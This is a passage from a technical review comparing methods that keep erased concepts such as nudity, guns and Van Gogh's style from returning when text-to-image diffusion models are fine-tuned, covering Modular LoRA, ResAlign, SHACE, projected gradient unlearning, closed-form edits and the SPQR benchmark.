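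Kim and colleagues could see Van Gogh's style returning in the ordinarily fine-tuned models, but in a simplified, cartoon-like form, which they argue held the score down. If they are right, the test understates re-emergence, and the advantage of Modular LoRA is larger than it looks. The control gives this explanation little support, because the unedited model still scored 0.314 after the same fine-tuning. Learning a cartoon style therefore does not by itself lower the score, although it may do so in a model that the erasure has already weakened. Kim and colleagues also say that evaluating artistic style is subjective and has no standard measure. A comparison by human judges, with style and subject rated separately, would have given stronger evidence.

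### Image quality

Kim and colleagues present two sets of quality scores, the first based on 10,000 images generated from ordinary captions. FID was 16.54 for the unedited model, 17.97 for the full version of ESD and 17.95 for the LoRA version. LPIPS measures how different an image looks from the one the unedited model generates for the same prompt. The LoRA version changed images more than the full version did, with an LPIPS score of 0.186 against 0.161.

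The paper describes these scores as showing the best trade-off between quality and safety. But the safety figures beside them, 3.90% unsafe images and 0.74% with exposed body parts, are the same as those for the LoRA version of ESD before any fine-tuning. The scores therefore show that a safety adapter damages ordinary images about as much as a full erasure does, but they don't measure image quality with both adapters attached.

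The second set compares Modular LoRA with full fine-tuning for DreamBooth. CLIP-I and DINO measure how closely the generated images resemble the photographed subject, and CLIP-T measures how well they match the prompt.

| | CLIP-I | CLIP-T | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.731 | 0.240 | 0.479 |
| Modular LoRA | 0.735 | 0.238 | 0.492 |

The differences are tiny and go in both directions, so the modular procedure seems to cause no noticeable loss when the model learns a single subject. The quadratic illustration predicts some loss of fit, but the amount depends on how much the safety change affects the new pictures, which may be very little for photographs of ordinary objects. Learning a whole new style is more demanding. The study used KID to measure how well ordinary fine-tuning learned the Pokémon style, but it gives no matching figure for Modular LoRA.

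### How far the results reach

Kim and colleagues tested the remedy less broadly than the problem. They showed the problem on FLUX.1 but tested Modular LoRA only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only with ESD and SDD, not MACE. All three large datasets consist of cartoon-style drawings, chosen because the style is simple and progress is easy to follow. Photographs of people would be a harder test, because they resemble the erased content much more closely, and a more common use.

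Each model also had just one task adapter. Users often combine several, such as one for a character and one for a style, and the safety adapter could fail if any of them interferes with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of adapter combine with minimal interference, but their evidence is the low rates of flagged images, on one model and one family of styles. They call Modular LoRA an "intermediate solution" and hope others will adopt it as a baseline.

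The 87% figure comes from one group's experiments, and two years later no published study appears to have replicated them or compared Modular LoRA with another defence. Alam and colleagues tested eleven safety methods under harmless fine-tuning, but Modular LoRA was not among them. Li and colleagues left it out when they compared their own defence with others, and Aladawi and colleagues compared theirs with Meta-Unlearning instead.

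Others have developed related designs. *AlignGuard* (Liu et al., 2025) trains a separate LoRA "safety expert" for each kind of harmful content and merges the experts into one adapter, which removes seven times as many harmful concepts as the methods it was compared with. For language models, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes LoRA adapters as "plug-and-play" safety patches. To see whether developers could keep a patch up to date, the researchers trained it in three rounds, each with a new group of known attacks. They did not extend the work to reasoning models or to attackers who adapt to the patch. Both projects support the idea that an adapter can hold a model's safety training, but neither trains the task adapter while the safety adapter is off, the step that distinguishes Modular LoRA.

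A replication would not be expensive. It could use a newer model and photographs, and include LoRA fine-tuning of a fully erased model as a third condition. It should also vary the strength of the safety adapter, because the quadratic illustration predicts that a stronger safety change leaves more for ordinary fine-tuning to cancel.

Kim and colleagues intend the method for companies that keep their weights private and fine-tune models on customers' pictures. They do not claim it stops someone who has the weights and wants to restore the erased content. Training the task adapter requires the unprotected base model, so a developer who releases weights for others to fine-tune would have to release that model, which the erasure was meant to replace.

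## The case for hardening the safety-tuned weights

Hardening is meant to make an erasure in the model's weights survive the user's fine-tuning, whereas Modular LoRA keeps the erasure in a separate module that is detached during that training. With hardening, the developer releases one set of safety-tuned weights, and users fine-tune them with whatever tool they like. Nobody has to detach or reattach a module, and the developer doesn't have to release the unprotected base model, so the approach also suits openly released models.

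The goal of hardening is what *Erased but Recoverable* calls erasure persistence, which means that a concept stays suppressed after later fine-tuning. Persistence is separate from how well the erasure worked initially. If a model produces nudity in 12% of test images both before and after fine-tuning, its erasure is persistent but mediocre. A model that goes from 2% to 6% has a less persistent erasure but is still safer than the first model.

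### Two methods from 2024

*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes an early attempt to protect models against users who fine-tune them on unsafe images. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities when it learns new ones. The contrastive method in the paper pushes clean and harmful images apart in the model's latent space, so that harmful abilities are harder to recover. When Li and colleagues tested the method, it made ordinary images noticeably worse and was only slightly more resistant than existing erasure methods.

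*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) also addresses deliberate retraining. Its method simulates an attack during the erasure and adds two aims to the training. The first is to shrink the gradients that harmful data would produce, which slows relearning. The second is to make those gradients oppose the ones from harmless data, so that retraining on harmful pictures also damages the model's ability to draw related harmless things. Aladawi and colleagues object that this damage occurs whether the user is malicious or legitimate.

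### ResAlign's training objective

ResAlign, which Li and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 with code and trained models, is aimed at harmless fine-tuning as well. They suspect that ordinary erasure is fragile because it reduces harm only at the exact weights where training stops. A user's fine-tuning then moves the model to nearby weights, which may be unsafe. ResAlign therefore runs trial fine-tunings during the erasure and penalises any harm they bring back. If θ stands for all the model's weights and θ_FT for the weights after a trial fine-tuning, the method minimises

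L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

L_harm is low when the model is bad at producing unsafe content. By default it is the negative of the ordinary denoising loss on a set of unsafe pictures, so training makes the model worse at predicting the noise in those pictures. R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the base model's. The term in brackets is the harm regained, and α and β are fixed weights.

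After collecting terms, the objective is (1 − β) L_harm(θ) + β L_harm(θ_FT) + αR(θ). With β between 0 and 1, ResAlign minimises a weighted average of the harm before and after fine-tuning, plus a penalty for damaging ordinary images. Unlike ESD, it needs a collection of unsafe images.

### Estimating the effect of later training

To reduce L_harm(θ_FT), the developer has to know how a small change to the weights now would affect harm after fine-tuning. By the chain rule, this gradient is (∂θ_FT/∂θ)ᵀ g, where g is the gradient of L_harm at the fine-tuned weights. The matrix ∂θ_FT/∂θ is difficult to compute because it is the product described in the previous section, with one factor for each training step. Computing it exactly would mean storing the whole fine-tuning run.

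Li and colleagues approximate it with a Moreau envelope. They treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a single problem:

θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

L_FT is the user's ordinary training loss, and the second term penalises distance from the starting weights. The coefficient γ (unrelated to the leakage measure γ used earlier) controls how far the weights can move, and it is 1 in their experiments. The approximation is reasonable because users usually start from a good model and train it briefly. At the solution the total gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives a linear system for the unknown gradient x:

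(H + I/γ) x = g/γ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT. They solve it approximately with Richardson iteration, starting from x₀ = 0:

xₖ₊₁ = g − γHxₖ

The method uses five steps. Each needs only the product of H with a vector, which standard software can compute without building H. The first step returns g, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning preserves every change to the starting weights. The later steps correct for directions that fine-tuning overwrites. IMMA, an older method for stopping a model from learning chosen concepts, and meta-unlearning both in effect stop after the first step.

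In the one-weight example from the previous section, fine-tuning preserves a share (1 − ηh)ⁿ of a change to the starting weight, while the Moreau envelope approximation gives 1/(1 + γh). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and n = 20 steps, γ = 2 is the closest match for gently curved directions. At a curvature h of 0.1, the actual share is 82% and the approximation gives 83%. At a curvature of 1, the figures are 12% and 33%. The approximation therefore overstates how much of a safety change survives in the most sharply curved directions, where the danger is greatest.

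Richardson iteration also converges only when γh is below 1. At γh = 2, five steps give 11 instead of the correct 0.33. Li and colleagues similarly found that a larger γ follows real fine-tuning more closely but makes training less stable, and that values up to 1 worked well. These errors affect only the direction of each correction. The method still measures the harm itself at weights reached by an actual trial fine-tuning.

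### Simulating many users

A developer doesn't know how users will fine-tune the model, and a defence trained against one set-up may fail on others. So in each round, ResAlign draws several set-ups at random, varying the data, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. For each set-up, it fine-tunes a copy of the current model and computes the five-step gradient. It then updates the original weights with the average of these gradients.

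Hardening works better with more set-ups per round. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures people had made with Stable Diffusion, the flagged rate was 9.2% with one set-up per round, 6.8% with three and 5.4% with five. Training the hardened models took about 44, 58 and 74 minutes respectively, far less time than training a new model on filtered data.

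The next table gives flagged rates after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB and on DreamBench++, a benchmark for personalised images. In the last two rows, ResAlign uses the losses from ESD and CA instead of its default harmful loss.

| Method | After DreamBench++ (%) | After DiffusionDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | 1.86 | 6.87 |
| IMMA | 7.52 | 13.21 |
| Meta-unlearning | 11.28 | 15.15 |
| ResAlign with ESD's loss | 8.20 | 11.82 |
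| ResAlign with CA's loss | 16.11 | 16.65 |

The ordinary erasure methods in the study did worse than both IMMA and meta-unlearning, and with some of them harm came close to its level before erasure. Li and colleagues attribute ResAlign's lead to its better gradient estimate and its varied set-ups. Even with one set-up per round, ResAlign scored 9.2% on DiffusionDB, better than both IMMA and meta-unlearning. But that version still drew a new set-up every round, so the result does not show how much each feature contributed.

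Much of the advantage comes from the default harmful loss. Before fine-tuning, the flagged rate was already 6.10% with ESD's loss and 12.30% with CA's. Fine-tuning raised these rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points, so the method does limit re-emergence with other losses too. But with the default loss, the model may produce distorted, mosaic-like images on harmful prompts and some related ones. A detector will classify these images as safe, so the flagged rate does not reflect the distortion, even when it affects harmless requests.

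The researchers also mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data and tried attacks adapted to the defence, and ResAlign remained effective. When all the fine-tuning pictures were unsafe, harm increased under every method, but least under ResAlign. The researchers think perfect resistance to such training is intrinsically difficult because diffusion models learn so well from a few examples.

### Whether flatness explains the result

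Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the penalty works. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the d weights by a small random amount of size σ, with an average of zero and no preferred direction. In a second-order Taylor expansion, the first-order term averages out and leaves

E[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)] ≈ (σ²/2d) · Tr(∇²L_harm(θ))

The trace on the right adds up the curvature of the harmful loss over all the weights. On this account, penalising regained harm steers the model towards a flat region, where small changes to the weights have little effect on that loss. Earlier methods would then be fragile because they reach sharp solutions, not because of the kind of data used for fine-tuning.

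The analysis is weakest where it assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights randomly. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the user's loss, so its average shift m is not zero. The first-order term ∇L_harm · m therefore remains, and for small shifts it is larger than the curvature term. This is the gradient conflict described in an earlier section. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the task adapter seemed to learn roughly the inverse of the safety adapter, which also suggests systematic movement. Li and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that ResAlign averages over many different set-ups, and they present the analysis as qualitative.

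The trace is also a reliable measure of flatness only at a minimum of the loss, where no direction curves downwards. ResAlign's default harmful loss is a squared error with its sign reversed, which has no minimum, so a lower trace can mean that the loss curves downwards more strongly. The ResAlign paper's argument that earlier methods reach sharp solutions is also weak, because the work it cites concerns training with large batches, while ESD trains on one image at a time.

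None of this is evidence against ResAlign itself. Its algorithm penalises harm after actual fine-tuning runs, including the effects of any systematic shift in the weights, so it could work for reasons the proposition doesn't cover.

### Keeping the erasure out of stable attention heads

*Erased but Recoverable* introduced SHACE (stable-head-aware concept erasure) in November 2026. SHACE first identifies the attention heads in the original model that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged. Each attention layer contains several heads, which match queries with keys in parallel, each with its own slice of the layer's weights. SHACE does not simulate fine-tuning during the erasure.

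The researchers fine-tuned the unedited model with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, a method that learns a new concept by changing a limited set of weights. The subjects were a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower, with several random seeds for each. Every 200 steps, up to 1,000, they found the eight main directions in each head's output and compared them with the original eight:

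similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are those directions before and after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means they span the same subspace, and 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular. A second measure is how much the size of the output changed. A head scores well if its similarity is high on average and in the worst run, and if neither measure varies much.

The method then freezes the 30 cross-attention heads with the highest scores during erasure. It does this by setting the gradient to zero for those heads' rows in the query, key and value matrices and their columns in the output matrix. The rest of the erasure resembles ESD, but it also mixes the embeddings of several prompts for the concept and uses 200 generated pictures of the concept.

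The researchers argue that the erasure should stay out of stable heads because later training keeps reusing these heads in their original form and so tends to restore them. This is not obvious, since an erasure might be expected to survive in a head that fine-tuning leaves alone. Their evidence is that, after erased models were fine-tuned, the outputs of stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. But this comparison covers only the state after fine-tuning, so the stable heads may have been closer all along because the erasure had changed them less.

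The control experiments are also mixed. On ordinary prompts for guns, freezing random or unstable heads worked just as well as freezing stable ones. On adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the concept back, SHACE's failure rate rose from 10% to 16% after DreamBooth training. It rose from 34% to 42% with random heads frozen, and from 28% to 38% with the least stable heads frozen. Choosing stable heads therefore erased the concept better to begin with, but the increases in failure rate after training were fairly similar.

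### SHACE and ResAlign in the same test

The main experiment fine-tuned every model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. The figures below are the percentages of ordinary test prompts that produced the erased concept. Co-Erasing uses both text and images to guide the erasure.

| Erased concept and method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns: ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
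| Guns: Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Guns: ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Guns: SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Nudity: ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Nudity: UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Nudity: Co-Erasing | 2 | 30 | 25 | 17 |
| Nudity: ResAlign | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Nudity: SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both defences did much better than the ordinary erasure methods. Co-Erasing is the most useful comparison because it suggests that thorough erasure is not enough to survive fine-tuning. It erased nudity as thoroughly as SHACE did, but lost much of that erasure after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog.

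SHACE had lower failure rates than ResAlign in every column, mainly because its rates started lower, but ResAlign's erasure persisted better through fine-tuning. On nudity, ResAlign's rate rose by 2, 2 and 0 percentage points, and SHACE's by 4, 2 and 0. The difference is clearer with adversarial prompts for nudity, where ResAlign's rate went from 38% to between 38% and 40%, and SHACE's went from 14% to between 26% and 32%.

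Van Gogh's style was easier to suppress. SHACE's rate on ordinary prompts went from 0% to between 0% and 6%, and ResAlign's from 8% to between 8% and 10%. UCE, which has no protection against fine-tuning, went from 2% to between 2% and 6%, so such protection made little difference for this style.

Freezing the heads can also help an existing method, ESD. With the 30 stable heads frozen, ESD reached 10% on guns after DreamBooth training, compared with 24% without freezing. With adversarial prompts it still reached 45%, compared with 51%.

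SHACE seems to harden a model against re-emergence without stopping it from learning other things. After DreamBooth training, the hardened model's pictures of the dog, a person and a vase resembled the reference photographs about as closely as the unedited model's did. For the person, the DINO score was 0.640 with SHACE, 0.641 with the unedited model and 0.614 with ResAlign.

### Projected gradient unlearning

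The 100 extra training steps that Aladawi and colleagues gave to erased models are another way of hardening them. The method is called projected gradient unlearning, and they adapted it from image classifiers in April 2026. The extra steps avoid the main directions in each layer's inputs for a set of reference concepts that look like the erased one. The developer keeps enough of these directions to cover a set share of the variation. If P projects onto them, the method replaces each layer's gradient G with

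G − GP

The extra steps continue ESD's own training for models erased with ESD, and use the ordinary denoising loss on the reference concepts for models erased with UCE or Receler.

The projection ensures that hardening does not change how a layer responds to inputs in the reference directions. In classifiers, it was meant to protect knowledge the model should keep. Because the projection applies only to the developer's gradients, it does not guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues claim that it does.

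A better argument that hardening might help comes from how training changes a linear layer. In plain gradient descent, the layer's gradient is the product of its output error and its input, so a user's training changes the layer only along the inputs that the user's pictures produce. If those inputs lie within the reference directions, training cannot alter the hardening, which lies outside them. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's update separately, so with them the protection would be only approximate. If this argument is right, the reference concepts should resemble the pictures users are likely to train on, but the researchers chose ones that resemble the erased concept. Comparing the two choices would be a useful test.

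The hardening test used the ten-stage fine-tuning sequence from *The Illusion of Unlearning*, with the same 30% detection threshold for counting a concept as returned. Without hardening, Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-u, returned at stage six and peaked at 71.4%. After hardening, it peaked at 28.6%, just below the threshold, so it did not count as returned. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth and reduced their peak from 75% to 40%. It also lowered the peak for Van Gogh's style under UCE from 24% to 14%, but the peak for golf balls under Receler rose from 20% to 25%.

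Meta-unlearning showed the opposite strengths. Golf balls never returned and peaked at 22.5%, while Van Gogh's style returned at stage seven and peaked at 35.2%. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a broad projection suits a style because a style is spread across many layers and can come back in many ways. They suggest that an object is more concentrated and easier to defend against with a simulated attack. One style and one object are too few to establish this pattern. The gap on Van Gogh's style is also only 6.6 points, and it looks decisive because the threshold falls between the two scores.

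Projected gradient unlearning is much faster and uses less memory than meta-unlearning, taking about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory instead of about 2 hours and more than 40 GB. But its settings need to be chosen carefully. Van Gogh's style stayed below the threshold when the reference directions covered 50% or 70% of the variation, but returned at stage eight when they covered 30% or 90%. The comparison also lacks a run with 100 more steps of ESD and no projection, so some of the benefit may come from the additional erasure rather than the projection.

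### Unfamiliar, longer and newer

Each of these defences prepares for a limited set of cases, and people will fine-tune a released model in ways that none of them covered. ResAlign samples fine-tuning set-ups, SHACE profiles three fine-tuning methods, and projected gradient unlearning depends on a list of reference concepts.

*Erased but Recoverable* tested this with two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the stable heads. BOFT multiplies the weights by orthogonal matrices, and LoHa is a relative of LoRA that multiplies two low-rank matrices entry by entry. SHACE's failure rate on guns rose from 0% to 4% with both methods, while ResAlign's rose from 4% to 14% with BOFT and 12% with LoHa. When the new subject was a person or a vase instead of a dog, SHACE's rate again reached 4%, and ResAlign's reached 10% for the person and 12% for the vase.

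These results favour SHACE, but they come from its own developers and cover only guns. Nearly all the gun figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so the difference between 4% and 14% may be only five images. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign works across a wide range of fine-tuning methods and datasets, but their tests could not include SHACE, which came later.

There is less evidence on longer training. With SHACE, the failure rate on guns was 6% after 200 and 400 steps of DreamBooth and 8% after 600, but the original DreamBooth recipe runs for about 1,000 steps, and Kim and colleagues trained for 5,000. Li and colleagues say that ResAlign withstands long fine-tuning and a wide range of learning rates, but acknowledge that their flatness analysis becomes less accurate when the weights move far. The ten-stage sequence is a harder test than fine-tuning on four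 pictures of a dog, and in that sequence hardening with projected gradients delayed the return of golf balls but did not prevent it.

Newer architectures are the largest gap for two of the methods. Aladawi and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion 1.4. SHACE worked on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, with failure rates on guns of 8%, 6% and 2% after DreamBooth training. But the developer has to repeat the profiling for each base model, which takes at least 30 runs of 1,000 steps to cover three fine-tuning methods, five subjects and two or more seeds. FLUX.1 processes text and image together in shared attention layers instead of separate cross-attention layers, so it is not clear which heads to profile.

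ResAlign depends less on one model design, because it needs only gradients and products of H with a vector. Li and colleagues report that it works on various diffusion models. However, it would need more compute for larger models, since every round fine-tunes several copies.

### Why the papers' figures cannot be ranked

ResAlign's results depend heavily on the test. In its developers' experiments, it had a flagged rate of 1.86% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. In *Erased but Recoverable*, it produced nudity on 12% of the prompts before any fine-tuning. Part of the difference may come from the nudity test, which counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies. The prompts also differ, and the second study may have used less suitable settings to train ResAlign.

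The other figures are even less comparable. A revival point, for example, cannot be converted into a flagged rate after 200 steps. The harmless data also vary, from four pictures of a dog to 500 pictures chosen for their similarity to the erased concept.

The head-to-head results also can't be combined into a single ranking, because the order depends on what the developer erased. ResAlign beat meta-unlearning on inappropriate content, and meta-unlearning beat projected gradient unlearning on golf balls but lost to it on Van Gogh's style. The comparisons do support a weaker conclusion, that hardened weights usually hold up better than ordinary erasure under the same harmless training.

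The benchmark built by Alam and colleagues could allow firmer conclusions because it tests every method with the same detectors and the same kinds of harmless data. Testing ResAlign, SHACE and projected gradient unlearning on it alongside Modular LoRA would be the first direct comparison of the two remedies. The results should include the failure rate before fine-tuning as well as the change afterwards, because SHACE and ResAlign each lead on one of these measures.

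## The case for choosing erasure and fine-tuning methods that hold

Some erasures already survive harmless fine-tuning without a separate safety adapter or hardened weights. UCE kept celebrities out of images after further training, and LoRA fine-tuning barely weakened the erasure when ESD had removed nudity across all the model's weights. On this view, a developer only needs to choose an erasure method with a good record and a fine-tuning method that does little to undo it. The approach also takes little extra work, because a closed-form edit such as UCE needs no training and the result works with ordinary fine-tuning tools.

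The broadest evidence comes from SPQR, a benchmark that Alam and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised. Its results favour closed-form edits, but its main score is hard to interpret.

### Eleven methods on one benchmark

Alam and colleagues applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless data, and tested it with harmful prompts. They used three fine-tuning profiles, called "Lite", which trains LoRA adapters, "Moderate", which trains only the cross-attention layers, and "Standard", which trains the whole U-Net.

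The data also came in three kinds. The general set has about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The multilingual sets each have about 5,000 image-caption pairs, with COCO captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. The domain sets contain about 5,000 artistic images, such as comics and anime, and about 5,000 medical images.

SPQR stands for safety (S), prompt adherence (P), quality (Q) and robustness (R). Safety is the share of images that the detectors do not flag before fine-tuning. Prompt adherence comes from the CLIP score and quality from FID, while robustness depends on how harmfulness changes during fine-tuning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a method cannot make up for one very low score with high scores elsewhere:

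SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

The table gives the results for the Standard profile. Scissorhands is the method called SHS in earlier sections, AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, and SPM stores the erasure in very small adapters.

| Method | Robustness, general | Robustness, multilingual | Robustness, domain | Overall, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.956 |
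| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.865 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.822 | 0.575 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.411 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 | 0.392 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.502 | 0.865 | 0.166 |

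RECE and UCE, the two purely closed-form methods, lead on general data. RECE also scores highest overall on the other two kinds of data, although MACE is slightly more robust on multilingual data and SalUn on domain data.

Every method was less robust after multilingual training than after domain training, and nine of the eleven were also less robust than after general training. Since the multilingual captions are translations of COCO captions, the language probably matters more than the pictures. The results vary a lot between languages. Forget-Me-Not scored 0.710 after training on Spanish captions and 0.042 after training on Hindi ones. The listed settings include only one random seed, so small differences between languages mean little.

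The scores on medical images may be high simply because a model trained on X-rays and brain scans draws more pictures that look like scans, in which the detectors find nothing to flag. Fine-tuning an unedited model on the same images would show how much this affects the scores, but the ranking doesn't include that control.

Fine-tuning on general data improved FID for all eleven methods and the CLIP score for ten. FID improved by 64 points for Forget-Me-Not and 57 for AdvUnlearn, the two least robust methods. A company that checked only image quality would conclude that the fine-tuning had gone well. In some cases the training was probably repairing damage from the erasure. EraseDiff's FID improved by 217 points, so its images must have been very poor beforehand.

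The quality scores may also miss subtler damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that FID and CLIP scores are insensitive to fine-grained losses of meaning in safety-tuned models. A high overall SPQR score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still follows detailed prompts well.

### What the robustness score measures

The benchmark defines robustness as

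R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is harmfulness after fine-tuning minus harmfulness before it. If nothing changes, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5. Alam and colleagues describe a method as robust if Δ is negligible, but by their formula such a method gets only half marks. A score near 1 requires the model to become safer during fine-tuning.

Safety is defined as 1 − h/100, so harmfulness h runs from 0 to 100 and Δ is in percentage points. (If h ran from 0 to 1, R could only lie between 0.27 and 0.73.) The paper and its supplement don't give the raw flagged rates before and after fine-tuning, but these can be calculated from the scores by working backwards through the formula. The table gives the results for general data, assuming that the safety and robustness scores come from the same prompts.

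| Method | Flagged before (%) | Implied change (points) | Implied rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2 | −3.9 | 2.3 |
| UCE | 7.4 | −2.8 | 4.6 |
| ESD | 6.4 | −0.8 | 5.6 |
| SPM | 8.0 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | −1.0 | impossible |
| MACE | 0.4 | −0.6 | impossible |
| Scissorhands | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | +1.7 | 12.3 |
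| Forget-Me-Not | 11.6 | +1.7 | 13.3 |

Read this way, the table does not show that fine-tuning often destroys safety. Seven of the eleven models became safer, and the largest rises were less than two points. The whole range is under six points, which is small for a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of safe images in the benchmark's check. STEREO and Scissorhands would also remain safer after fine-tuning than RECE and UCE, despite their much lower robustness scores.

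The published scores in two rows are inconsistent with the published formula. A model that starts at a rate of 0.2% can score at most 0.55, because its rate can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, but SalUn scored 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA.

The robustness column may instead hold the share of images that were still safe after fine-tuning. The flagged rates would then be 2.0% for RECE, 5.8% for UCE, 31.6% for ESD and 85.1% for Forget-Me-Not, which fits the frequent breakdowns that Alam and colleagues describe. But this fit is weak evidence, because any number between 0 and 1 could be a share, and this reading contradicts the printed definition. Only the raw rates could show which reading is correct.

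Li and colleagues report raw rates, averaged over three runs. After 200 steps of full fine-tuning, ESD's flagged rate rose from 6.8% to 16.6% on DreamBench++ and to 22.1% on DiffusionDB. AdvUnlearn's rose from 1.8% to 10.4% on DreamBench++ and to 29.8% on DiffusionDB. Under the SPQR formula, even ESD's smaller rise of 9.8 points would give a score of about 0.00005. The formula gives rises of 10 and 50 points almost the same score, although the difference would matter greatly to users.

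Alam and colleagues varied the weights of the four scores, the normalisation and the steepness of the robustness curve to test whether their ranking depends on these choices. The same three methods ranked highest each time. These checks show that how the scores are combined matters little. They don't test the harmfulness figures, and changing the steepness can't reorder the robustness column.

Under either reading of the scores, RECE and UCE ranked highest on general data with ViSU, the main set of harmful prompts. The ranking doesn't show how much unsafe content came back or whether the top methods result in the safest models.

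UCE's robustness also depended on the prompts, at 0.670 on I2P and 0.384 on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. Averaged over the three prompt sets, UCE fell to fourth place with 0.665, while RECE stayed first with 0.871. The case for RECE is therefore stronger than for closed-form edits in general.

### Why closed-form edits may hold

UCE redirects an erased concept's text vector to a harmless replacement. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that this leaves a gap. The word "nudity" no longer works, but some other vector v may now produce the output that the word used to produce. Their method, RECE (reliable and efficient concept erasure), finds such a vector by minimising

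Σ ‖Wv − W0c‖² + λ‖v‖²

Here c is the concept's original text vector, W0 is a key or value matrix before the edit, W is the same matrix after it, and the sum covers all the edited matrices. The minimum has an exact solution:

v = (λI + ΣWᵀW)⁻¹ (ΣWᵀW0) c

RECE then erases v with another UCE edit and repeats the search (three times for nudity). The λ term keeps v short, because erasing a long vector damages unrelated concepts. The procedure takes about three seconds.

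Gong and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. It found 646 with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 with UCE and 66 with RECE. The combined count for female breasts, female genitalia and buttocks was 248 with the unedited model, 48 with UCE and 8 with RECE. These counts precede any further fine-tuning, so they show how thoroughly RECE erases nudity but not how well the erasure lasts. The UCE result also differs sharply from the one in *ScaleErasure*, where UCE slightly increased detections of the same three body parts. UCE's results on nudity evidently depend on how the researchers set it up.

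A short calculation suggests why such edits could last. In plain gradient descent, training changes a key or value matrix by a sum of terms aᵢcᵢᵀ, where cᵢ is a text vector from a caption and aᵢ is an error signal. The output for the erased concept's vector e therefore changes by

ΔW e = Σ aᵢ (cᵢ · e)

If the captions' vectors are nearly perpendicular to e, this change is close to zero and the edit survives. The overlap won't be exactly zero, because the text encoder mixes information between words. Training can still change other parts of the network, but those parts no longer receive the usual signal for the concept.

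This could also explain the poor results with translated captions. A text encoder that learned mainly from English may not separate Arabic or Hindi captions clearly from other text, so their vectors may overlap more with the erased one. Researchers could check this by measuring cᵢ · e for each set of captions before training.

Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly suspect that UCE lasts because it redirects the concept directly and its edit stays within the cross-attention layers. MACE instead redirects the surrounding words and adds trained adapters, which may make it more vulnerable. The edit's location can't be the whole explanation, because their main ESD experiments also changed cross-attention layers and the erased celebrities still came back. This may be because ESD's training also changes the query and output matrices, which process image features and so keep changing regardless of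 the caption.

### A stable score can hide a weak erasure

An edit to the words works best when the unwanted content depends on particular words. Generating a celebrity's face usually requires the celebrity's name, but many ordinary phrases can produce violent images. That may be why UCE removed so little unsafe content in the experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its score was 0.649 before fine-tuning and 0.670 afterwards.

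Unsafe content from MACE rose more, from 0.275 to 0.319, but was still less than half as much as from UCE. If these increases are entered in percentage points, the SPQR formula would give UCE a robustness of 0.11 and MACE 0.01. A developer who chose by robustness alone would pick UCE, the less safe model. The safety score is meant to correct for this.

UCE isn't always stable either. In *Erased but Recoverable*, UCE's failure rate on nudity roughly doubled after brief training on pictures of a dog, which is the strongest evidence against relying on it for nudity. RECE might do better, but that experiment did not include it.

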